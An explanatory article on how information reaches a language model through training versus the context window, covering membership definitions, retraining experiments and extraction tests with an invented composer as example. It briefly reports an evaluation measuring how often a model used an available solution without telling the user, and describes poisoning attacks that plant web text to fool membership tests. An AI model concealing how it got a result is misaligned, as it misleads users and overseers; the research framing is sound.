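# What it means for a language model to have seen something: training exposure and context exposure

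## Two ways information reaches a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Information can reach a model in two ways. A developer may have used it to build the model, or it may be in the text the model is processing when it answers. People ask whether the model has "seen" the information in both cases, but the two routes leave different traces and require different tests.

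Suppose that a fictional composer, Ilse Varn, was born in Tromsø, Norway. If a user asks a model where Varn was born and the model answers "Tromsø", the answer could have come from its training data or from its context.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry on the list comes next. Software picks one entry according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

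The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The training software runs a piece of text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Training on a sentence about Varn therefore changes many weights by tiny amounts, and no single weight stores the sentence. The developer normally freezes the weights when training ends, and answering a question does not change them.

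The same probabilities give a measure of how well a text fits a model. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and researchers usually average it over the text's $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the log-likelihood is the log-probability of one token given the tokens before it. Suppose that "Tromsø" is a single token, and that after "Ilse Varn was born in" a model gives it a probability of 0.02 before training on the sentence and 0.30 afterwards. The term for that token rises from about −3.9 to about −1.2. If "Oslo" then has a probability of 0.40, the model will still answer "Oslo" more often, so the log-likelihood can show an effect of training that is not apparent from the model's answers.

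Training starts with pretraining on a huge, varied body of text and ends with post-training on a much smaller set, which turns the model into a usable assistant. The term "midtraining" has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two, typically on more specialized text, such as code and mathematics, mixed with some general text.

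Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and long-document training on a further 50 or 100 billion. Post-training then has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

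According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training used 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of the total. Post-training still matters as a route for information. The post-training set of SmolLM3, another open model, is about as small, and it includes synthetic questions derived from the training portion of GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics. A sentence about Varn could enter at any stage. In reinforcement learning, the information can enter without the sentence. If a grader rewards "Tromsø" and penalizes "Oslo", the scores alone push the weights towards the right city.

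Commercial developers disclose much less. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what they should publish. Under this scheme, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, synthetic text from other models, chats that users allowed Anthropic to use, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

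The training cutoff is the date at which the training data ends, but in practice it is imprecise. The datasets behind Claude Opus 5 have different cutoffs, and Anthropic collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month of the model's release. Yet Anthropic's instructions to the model put its "reliable knowledge cutoff" at the end of May. Developers may also give two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a reliable-knowledge cutoff and a training-data cutoff, although both fall in June 2026. A cutoff is thus a rough guide to what the data contains. If someone had published Varn's birthplace a year before the stated date, the text might still be missing, and a text from a few weeks after that date might be included because one dataset was collected late.

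### The context window

The second route is the context, the tokens available to the model while it produces an answer. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the window as a kind of "working memory", distinct from the training corpus, and gives its size as up to one million tokens on the company's current models. Accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens in the context grows.

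The context window holds more than the user's question. It usually includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service. It may also include worked examples, which show the model a task and its solution. Bansal and Agarwal (2026) note in *Beyond the Parameters* that such examples can adapt a model to a new task without changing its weights. (They also call knowledge in the weights "parametric context", which blurs the distinction this section draws.) Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and paste passages into the input. Tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code return their output there. The window also contains the model's own earlier answers and, for many current models, the reasoning it wrote before them.

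*Explore the context window*, Anthropic's illustrated guide to its coding tool, describes a session in which the window holds 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. These include 4,200 tokens of system prompt, 1,800 of project instructions, 680 of notes the model saved in earlier sessions, and several smaller items. The user's request to fix a bug adds 45 tokens. The model then opens four files, which add 6,900 tokens, though the user's screen shows little more than the files' names.

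So a user can easily be wrong about what is in the input, often because of saved notes. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), memory that carries over between conversations is on by default for individual plans. If a user mentioned Ilse Varn in March, a note about Varn may be in the context of a conversation in August. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that in one conversation Claude was following instructions that were not in the system prompt Anthropic publishes. Claude's output attributed these to blocks for memory, search and other features that follow the published text. A model's account of its own input needs some caution, but this one fits the coding session, where the user also cannot see most of the material at the start.

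### Two kinds of exposure and four questions

Training exposure means that information reached the model through data or feedback used to set its weights. Context exposure means that the information is in the input the model reads while answering. Knowledge in the weights is what a model can produce or use without finding it in the input. Researchers usually call this parametric knowledge, as Augenstein (2025) does in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

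*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for that model, contains an example of context exposure without training exposure, or something very close to it. The prompt states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. It adds that these events came after the training cutoff, so that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". The public record doesn't quite support the word "only", because Anthropic collected some training data into July. The model certainly receives this information through the prompt, though, and it is doubtful that it also received it through training. For most facts about commercial models, nobody outside the company can determine even this much about how the model was exposed to them.

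"Has the model seen it?" runs four questions together:

1. Was the information in the training data?
2. Did the weights keep it?
3. Is it in the input now?
4. Did it cause this answer?

For Varn, the first question is whether any stage of training included a text that gives Tromsø as Varn's birthplace. Answering it requires access to the training data and a rule for what counts as the same text. The second is whether that text left a detectable trace in the trained model. Training on one sentence among trillions of tokens may leave none. The third is whether the birthplace is in the context window now. A web page with Varn's biography counts only once a search tool has put its text into the input. The information can also be lost later, because some systems replace the conversation with a summary when a long session fills the window, and the summary may omit Varn's birthplace.

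The fourth question is about cause, and a yes to any of the others does not settle it. A passage about Varn can be in the context while the model answers from its weights, and Augenstein cites evidence that models often ignore the context they have. A related problem arises in programming, where a solution can be available without the model using it. In an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) set tasks whose solution was available on the same computer, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measured how often the model used the solution without telling the user.

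### Closed-book and open-book tests

The basic way to separate the two routes is to ask the model the same question twice, once on its own (a closed-book test) and once with a passage that contains the answer (an open-book test). Each test can be run with or without training exposure, which gives four combinations.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured all four in *NanoKnow*, using nanochat, a family of small models with a public pretraining corpus of about 97 million web documents. They took 10,570 questions from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers come from Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents in the corpus, looked for the answer in them, and had another model check that the surrounding text answered the question. About 71 percent of the questions passed. The table shows the scores of one model with 1.9 billion weights beside the matching cases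 for Ilse Varn.

| Birthplace in training data? | Passage in context? | Where "Tromsø" could come from | Correct answers on SQuAD, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (closed-book) | Weights or a guess | 11.4% |
| Yes | Yes (open-book) | Passage, weights or a guess | 67.2% |
| No | No (closed-book) | A guess | 1.5% |
| No | Yes (open-book) | Passage or a guess | 55.4% |

In the first row, the answers were in the pretraining data, but the model failed to produce nearly nine in ten of them, which shows how much the first two questions differ. The third row is close to zero, as it should be, and the few correct answers may come from lucky guesses or from documents that the search missed.

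The gap between 67.2 and 55.4 percent is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues take it as a sign that knowledge in the weights complements the passage. They may well be right, but the two groups contain different questions, and facts that appear on many web pages may simply be easier to ask about and to find in a passage. The gap shrank to about five points when a second model judged the answers, replacing exact word matching.

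*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes closer to an experiment on training exposure, because it changes the training text and keeps the questions the same. After training on ordinary text, a LLaMA model with 3 billion weights correctly answered 40.3 percent of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall. The version trained on anonymized text correctly answered 3.8 percent. The models had no passage to read, so nearly all of the first model's success depended on what its training text contained.

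A closed-book failure is weaker evidence about what a model retained from training than a closed-book success. The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million weights, got at most 0.5 percent of the closed-book SQuAD questions right even when the answer was in their training data. But they scored only 4 to 9 percent when given the original passage. They could hardly answer questions at all, so their closed-book scores are little evidence of what they retained. Larger models have a milder form of this problem. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for whole lists of facts, distinguishes failures to know the facts from failures to assemble them. Gemma 4 31B trailed GPT-5.4 mini closed-book but overtook it when both had the source page, so the two tests can rank models differently.

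### Why a correct answer is not enough

If the model answers "Tromsø" in an open-book test, its situation could be that of the second or fourth row of the table, or it could have guessed. Varn sounds Scandinavian, and a model that guesses among Norwegian cities will sometimes be right. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, describes two systems that both score 0.60 with the evidence in the context. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the evidence added 0.50 to the first system's score and 0.10 to the second's. This difference can't be seen from the open-book score alone.

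Xia therefore adds a reference condition in which the model gets only the passages it needs, and computes the share of the possible gain that a given input achieves:

$$R_c=\frac{S_c-S_{no}}{S_{oracle}-S_{no}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score with the input under study, $S_{no}$ the score with no evidence and $S_{oracle}$ the score with the isolated passages. If the isolated passages would raise both systems' scores to 0.90, the first system has gained 0.50 of a possible 0.80 and the second 0.10 of a possible 0.40. The ratio is meaningless when the passages don't improve the score, which happens when the model already answers well without them. It also describes a set of questions, so it cannot be used to establish what caused any single answer.

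Invented facts help an experimenter tell how information reached a model. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of writing a passage into a model's weights, shows sample answers about a passage on Super Bowl 50. The original model already answered several of the questions without the passage, so the sample could not show that the method had taught it anything. The paper tests that separately with counterfactual facts. Because Ilse Varn is invented, an experimenter can decide whether the composer's birthplace goes into the training data, the context, both or neither. The model could still guess correctly, but this would be improbable across a dozen invented composers with unlikely birthplaces. The control works only while the invented facts stay private, since a published example can end up in the next model's training data.

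Outside such experiments, nobody controls both routes, yet four kinds of claim about real models depend on them. A benchmark score is clean only if the test's questions and answers did not reach the model in training or through a search during the test. A claim that a model has unlearned some data is about what remains in the weights, and a refusal to answer does not show what remains there. A claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge is also about the weights, but a document in the context may supply the missing knowledge. A claim that personal data is safe must cover both what the model can reproduce from its weights and what prompts, retrieved files and saved notes can expose.

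## What counts as being in the training data

Suppose an investigator searches all of a model's training data for the sentence "Ilse Varn was born in Tromsø" and finds no exact copy, but one page contains "Tromsø is the birthplace of Ilse Varn". The developer didn't copy the sentence the investigator searched for, but the model still had a chance to learn the fact. Membership, the property of having been in the training data, therefore needs a rule for when two texts count as the same.

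### Rules that compare texts

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts a text as being in the training data only if an identical copy is there. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this rule brittle for language models, because a model trained on a copy with one comma missing has still seen the content.

A looser rule uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, the Varn sentence has six tokens and four 3-grams: "Ilse Varn was", "Varn was born", "was born in" and "born in Tromsø". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the training data. Setting n to the length of the whole text requires an exact match, and smaller values accept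 partial matches. Developers use similar rules to look for test questions in their training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3.

Near-duplicate rules measure how far apart two texts are. If $D$ is the training data, $d$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance, Cooper and colleagues count a text $s$ as a member when

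$$d(y,s)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for some } y \text{ in } D$$

A common choice for $d$ is edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. $d$ can also measure distance in meaning. A separate model then converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. Such a rule can cover paraphrases and, if the embedding model is multilingual, translations.

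The table applies the four rules to the sentence "Ilse Varn was born in Tromsø". Each row describes a case where the text on the left is the only relevant text in the training data.

| Text in the training data | Exact match | Shared 3-gram | At most one word changed | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varn was born in Bergen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edvard Grieg was born in Bergen | No | Yes | No | No |
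| Tromsø is the birthplace of Ilse Varn | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ilse Varn ble født i Tromsø (Norwegian) | No | No | No | Yes |

With n set to 3, the Varn sentence counts as a member because it shares "was born in" with a sentence about Grieg. Raising n to 4 removes that match but keeps the match with the sentence that gives the wrong city, and no n above 2 matches the two texts that give the correct birthplace. The rule about meaning does best here, but only because the table assumes a perfect judge of meaning. A real embedding might well place "born in Bergen" very close to "born in Tromsø".

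Any of these rules must also specify a unit, such as a book or a passage. Cooper and colleagues chose *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a book that Llama 3.1 could not have trained on, to compare with *The Hunger Games*, an earlier novel by the same author. The later novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so some of its passages were very probably in the training data although the book was not. Frequency matters too, since a sentence that occurs once and one that occurs ten thousand times are both members, but it would be odd to expect the same effect from them. A public index now gives the exact number of times any sequence occurs in the pretraining data of two open model families, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses these counts to treat membership as a dose.

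### Removing text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested n-gram membership by deleting text and retraining. They first trained models of GPT-2's design, with up to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave a model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 sequences exactly.

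Next they removed these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The exact filter deleted only full 50-token copies, while stricter filters deleted any 50-token window that shared a shorter n-gram with one of the sequences. The table shows the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model.

| Filter | Training tokens kept (approx.) | Removed sequences the new model still completed |
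|---|---|---|
| Exact (n = 50) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

The shares were similar for the other model sizes, except that the smallest model still completed 48 percent under the exact filter. The 40 percent figure does not apply to training text in general, because it covers only sequences that the first model could already complete, and those are unusually repetitive or predictable.

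To find out why the sequences survived, Liu and colleagues picked a few at random, searched the original data for passages within 20 token edits, and found near-duplicates of every one. For example, the new model could still recite part of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. One remaining copy left out the words "speedy and public", and another omitted a comma and lowercased "state". Such copies share long runs of tokens with the deleted text, but an exact filter misses them. Other surviving sequences came from templates, such as the citation format of a study-guide website, in which only the title and dates change.

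The sequences that survived the 5-gram filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen the particular text, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and numbered headings. A list of US presidents with their terms of office also survived. This is harder to call a pattern, and the model presumably learned the dates from pages that set them out differently. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model produces a distinctive text without similar texts or an obvious pattern to go on. However, the search was expensive and covered only a handful of sequences.

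In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-filter condition on a larger scale. They retrained OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within the same training run. For this one, they chose 1,000 sequences that the original model could complete and replaced every training passage that contained an exact copy. The retrained model still completed 74.4 percent of the sequences. This figure may be so much higher than 40 percent because many of the memorized texts they found were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist on the web in many slightly different versions. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not repeat the stricter filters, so the 1 percent result comes only from the original study.

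### Training on altered copies

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They then trained existing models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, on the altered copies alone.

One method cut the text into chunks and surrounded each chunk with random tokens. It worked poorly, and with chunks of 25 tokens most models could not put the text back together. Replacing tokens at intervals was far more effective. For the Varn sentence, one copy might be "Ilse ▢ was ▢ in ▢" and another "▢ Varn ▢ born ▢ Tromsø", where each box stands for a random token. Neither copy contains two consecutive words of the original, but together they contain all of it in the right positions. With about half of the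 tokens replaced, even the smallest model learned to complete one of the texts word for word. Flipping letters between upper and lower case also worked in most settings, because "TrOmSø" breaks into different tokens from "Tromsø". Larger models generally did better. According to Liu and colleagues' poster for the study, about ten weight updates were enough.

These results strongly suggest that no choice of n works. A large n misses near-duplicates from which a model can learn the whole text, while a small n matches ordinary phrases. The 5-gram filter deleted nearly a third of the training data and still left some completions possible. Someone who wants a model to learn a text can also break it into pieces shorter than any reasonable n an auditor announces.

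Liu and colleagues think a better measure of distance would not solve the problem. Making 2,000 altered copies of an article requires having the article, so its wording reaches the model through the way someone built the dataset. A rule that compares the article with one training text at a time does not account for this. They conclude that a definition of membership has to include the auxiliary information available to the training process, including what enters when the data is prepared. This diagnosis fits the altered copies well. It is less clearly needed for the deletion experiment, where ordinary near-duplicates explain most of the result, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not produce the stronger effect with naturally occurring text.

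Cooper and colleagues object to the use of these results as evidence that verbatim output says little about training. In their view near-duplicates are "functionally members", so many of the supposedly unseen sequences had been in the training data all along. This is a good answer to the 40 percent figure. It does not cover the altered copies, since a text with half of its tokens replaced lies far outside any tolerance that one would normally call near-verbatim. (Cooper and colleagues themselves allow five token edits in fifty.)

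There is also direct evidence that near-duplicates leave much the same trace as the text itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on news articles, independently varying whether an article was in the data and whether slightly different versions from other outlets were. They then applied membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, their main test flagged 99.7 percent of absent articles as members when another version was in the data. A simpler test based on log-likelihood flagged 88 percent of such articles, but only 10 percent when the related texts were paraphrases with almost no wording in common. At least after light training, then, the trace depends much more on wording than on meaning. Liu,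 Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors state whether their claim is about one document or a family of similar ones.

### Counting neighbours in meaning as members

*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) argues that widening the definition of a member from exact matches to include every close neighbour of a training text does not make membership tests reliable. The paper considers an attacker who plants text on the web, where an honest developer later collects it. The attacker tries to make a membership test give the wrong answer about a chosen text without changing the right answer under the agreed definition.

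To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a neighbour of the chosen text and swaps tokens one at a time until it no longer meets the definition of a neighbour. The attacker picks swaps that keep the model's internal response to the altered text close to its response to the chosen text, so training on either has a similar effect. To hide a real member, the attacker edits an unrelated text until it barely qualifies as a neighbour, for instance by inserting a single shared 7-gram. The chosen text then counts as a member, although the model has learned almost nothing about it.

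Mangaokar and colleagues tried this on Pythia, an open family of models, with 500 target records among 100,000 passages from Wikipedia. They measured each test by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the test scores every non-member above every member. The table shows the strongest of five tests on a dataset of personal details.

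| Definition of a neighbour | AUC before the attack | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a 7-gram | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Small edit distance | 0.642 | 0.337 |
| Similar embedding | 0.632 | 0.281 |

They also prove a general limit. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be a test's advantage over guessing on ordinary data and $A_{\text{poisoned}}$ its advantage under attack. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}}+A_{\text{poisoned}}\le\delta^*$$

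where $\delta^*$ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta^*$ is zero, and a test that beats guessing by some margin on clean data must do worse than guessing by at least that margin under attack. A better test gives the attacker more to turn around.

The experiments covered only further training of existing models, and each false alarm required an attacker to plant ten texts deliberately. The tests were also weak before any attack. The argument concerns tests that examine only the model, so a neighbour rule may still work well for an investigator who can search the data. But the underlying problem, which the altered copies exposed, is that closeness between texts poorly predicts how training on one will affect a model's treatment of the other. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest definitions that depend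 on the model.

### What the model would have been without the text

The counterfactual definition does this. Instead of looking for similar texts, it compares the model with the one that the same training would have produced without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training text $x$ as

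$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the model's performance on $x$, which they measure as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The first term averages over models trained on $x$, and the second over models that were not. If models trained on a text predict 90 percent of its tokens correctly and the others predict 35 percent, the text's score is 0.55. A stock phrase that both groups predict almost perfectly scores close to zero.

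To estimate the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. They used the same 400 models to score every document in a dataset. A news report printed in capitals scored 0.65, while an automatically generated notice about stock options, one of many with the same wording, scored 0.04.

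The same calculation works for two different texts. The counterfactual influence of a training text $x_i$ on a target $x_t$ is the amount by which including $x_i$ lowers the model's loss $L$ on $x_t$, where loss is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

$$I(x_i\Rightarrow x_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x_i\notin D}\big[L(x_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_i\in D}\big[L(x_t)\big]$$

Measuring influence gives the right result for the altered copies of the Lyles article. The copies share almost no n-grams with the article, but the model could not complete the article without them, so as a group they have a large influence on the completion.

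Near-duplicates also complicate the counterfactual definition. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 models on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records, some of which had four near-duplicates. On average, a unique record's influence on itself was 1.41, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models' answers matched the records with near-duplicates about five times as closely. If forty websites give Ilse Varn's birthplace, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so scoring each document separately would make it seem that none of them mattered. The counterfactual definition therefore also needs a unit, which should often be the whole group of texts that carry the same content.

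The more serious objection is that training a frontier model even once is expensive, and nobody will train hundreds of them to learn about one document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the formula as part of a search for a cheaper alternative. Approximations called influence functions avoid retraining, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that they are fragile. Occasionally a real counterfactual exists. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with selected documents swapped in. They compared the result with the released model, which started from the same random seed and otherwise used the same data. Even so, the effect varied so much between documents that it was hard to judge any single one. For commercial models, the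 counterfactual is mostly useful for defining what a test is meant to estimate.

### Which definition for which question

Copyright disputes are largely about wording, so a near-duplicate rule with a stated tolerance, applied to passages, fits them best. A rule based on meaning would also count reviews and summaries of a novel as copies of it. Some narrower disputes depend on which copy the developer used, as when a news agency's article appeared on fifty sites and the developer had a licence for one of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that only outside records, such as the dataset itself or access logs, can show which copy it was.

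Wording matters much less for privacy. A reworded medical record still reveals the diagnosis, as Mangaokar and colleagues point out, so the rule has to cover any text that conveys the information about the person. The counterfactual definition is useful for measuring how much one person's record changed the model, which is a separate privacy question. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on that change in the worst case. But this limit gives little protection if the same details appear in twenty other records.

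Benchmark contamination also calls for a broad rule, because a paraphrased or translated test question can help a model as the original would. An n-gram search is a reasonable first screen, but a clean result doesn't rule out contamination, and Liu and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could train on altered questions that the search would miss. Ideally, we would know how the model would have scored if it had not trained on the test material in any form.

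Safety questions depend least on whether an exact string was in the training data. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it matters little whether one particular paper was in its training data, since the same knowledge may be spread over many textbooks and articles. The useful comparison is with a model trained without the whole topic, and even that model needs testing, because Liu and colleagues' retrained models still produced some of the text removed from their training data. When a model has learned something from rewards, there may be no text to search for.

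## What a model keeps from its training data

Suppose a search of the training data finds a short biography of Ilse Varn. The model had training exposure to the biography, but it may still be unable to recite it. Even a model that can recite it may fail to answer when a user asks where Varn was born. Having trained on a text, being able to recite it and being able to answer questions about it are different properties that need separate tests.

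### Extraction tests

To find out whether a model can recite a text, researchers usually run an extraction test. They split the text in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if $s$ follows some $k$-token prefix in the training data and the model produces $s$ when given that prefix. The paper uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each test has a single yes-or-no result. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with those digits, the number is extractable.

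Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion weights. The largest model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 33 percent of cases after a 50-token prefix and in 65 percent after a 450-token prefix. They call this the "discoverability phenomenon", because some of what a model has memorized shows only when the prefix is long enough. These rates are much higher than for typical text, because their sample over-represented text that occurs many times in the training data.

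But the prefix is also context exposure. With a 450-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, nine tenths of the sequence is in the input. A longer prefix can raise the probability of the suffix in two ways. It can single out one text among trillions of tokens, so that whatever the weights retain of that text affects the output. It can also supply the topic, names and style, which make the suffix easier to guess even for a model that never trained on the text.

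In an extreme case, the prompt contains the whole text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct such prompts for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 other passages, and the model copied both kinds at the same rate. This copying is clearly not evidence of memorization, but less obvious prompts can have the same flaw. One published method searches for a short, odd-looking prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. It works for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take, but Cooper and colleagues found that it also works, with the same model, for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made years after the model's training ended.

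The remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on. Carlini and colleagues did a version of this with GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number series, repetitions and common phrases.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on the same books. With longer prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce more of the books in its training data, though the gains levelled off and some passages never became extractable. For a novel published after the model's cutoff, no prefix length produced anything beyond the copyright notice and popular quotations. Among about 62,000 other continuations,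 the highest probability was below $10^{-15}$. So a long prefix does not by itself make an unseen 50-token passage extractable.

Short suffixes are much weaker evidence of memorization. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens in 7.5 percent of cases on Wikipedia passages from its training data, and in about 1.8 percent of cases on comparable unseen passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction.

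Real prompts often contain more than the prefix. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, took 50,000 web passages and gave three open models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each, either alone or after a related or unrelated document. They counted a passage as extractable if the model assigned the next 32 tokens a total probability above about one in ten million. For Llama 3 8B, the number of passages extractable in at least one condition rose from 318 with the shortest prefix to 858 with the longest. Adding a document mostly affected passages near the threshold. It pushed more of them below the threshold than above it, but a few were extractable only when a document came first.

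The main experiments had no unseen passages for comparison, so better prediction may explain part of the rise with prefix length. In a side experiment that is perhaps more useful for anyone testing a chatbot, Satvaty and colleagues placed the prefix inside the format of a chat message, and measured memorization fell substantially in all three models. In that format the model had to reply to a message, whereas in training it had continued a text. So a chatbot that does not recite Varn's biography may still have memorized it.

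### Extraction by repeated sampling

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but most chatbots choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability $q$ that a single sample reproduces the whole suffix. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. The probability that the suffix appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

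$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes 230 attempts.

Greedy decoding can miss a text that is easy to extract with random sampling. In one example, the model's most probable token matched the training text for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced the entire suffix 16.2 percent of the time, so ten attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of producing it at least once. On 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent, while unlimited sampling could extract 9 percent. Hayes and colleagues also ran the test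 on unseen emails to check that chance did not explain the result. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4 percent of the training emails had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 percent of the unseen ones.

The same measure shows how unevenly a model retains its training data. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, were both in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. In their 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues computed the share of each book that lies in some 50-token suffix with a $q$ of at least 1 percent. It was 91 percent for *Harry Potter* and 0.4 percent for *Sandman Slim*. The model could also generate a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. The prefix problem hardly arises here, because the model itself generated almost all of the text before any given passage.

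A failed extraction test for *Sandman Slim* would be weak evidence about whether the book was in the training data, and it would not show that the weights retained none of its wording. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues used unseen books to work out how probable a 50-token passage must be before ordinary prediction no longer explains it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds lay between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage with a probability of $10^{-20}$ can therefore count as memorized, although nobody could draw enough samples to see it. Cooper and colleagues call memorized text "extractable" only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

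### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

A model can reproduce training text exactly for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied every sequence that the Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prefix, and sorted them into three groups.

| Term | Rule used in the study | Possible example for Ilse Varn |
|---|---|---|
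| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | A biographical note that dozens of concert halls reprinted |
| Reconstruction | The text repeats itself or counts upwards | A catalogue that runs "Op. 1, Op. 2, Op. 3" |
| Recollection | Neither of the above | A sentence from a single concert review |

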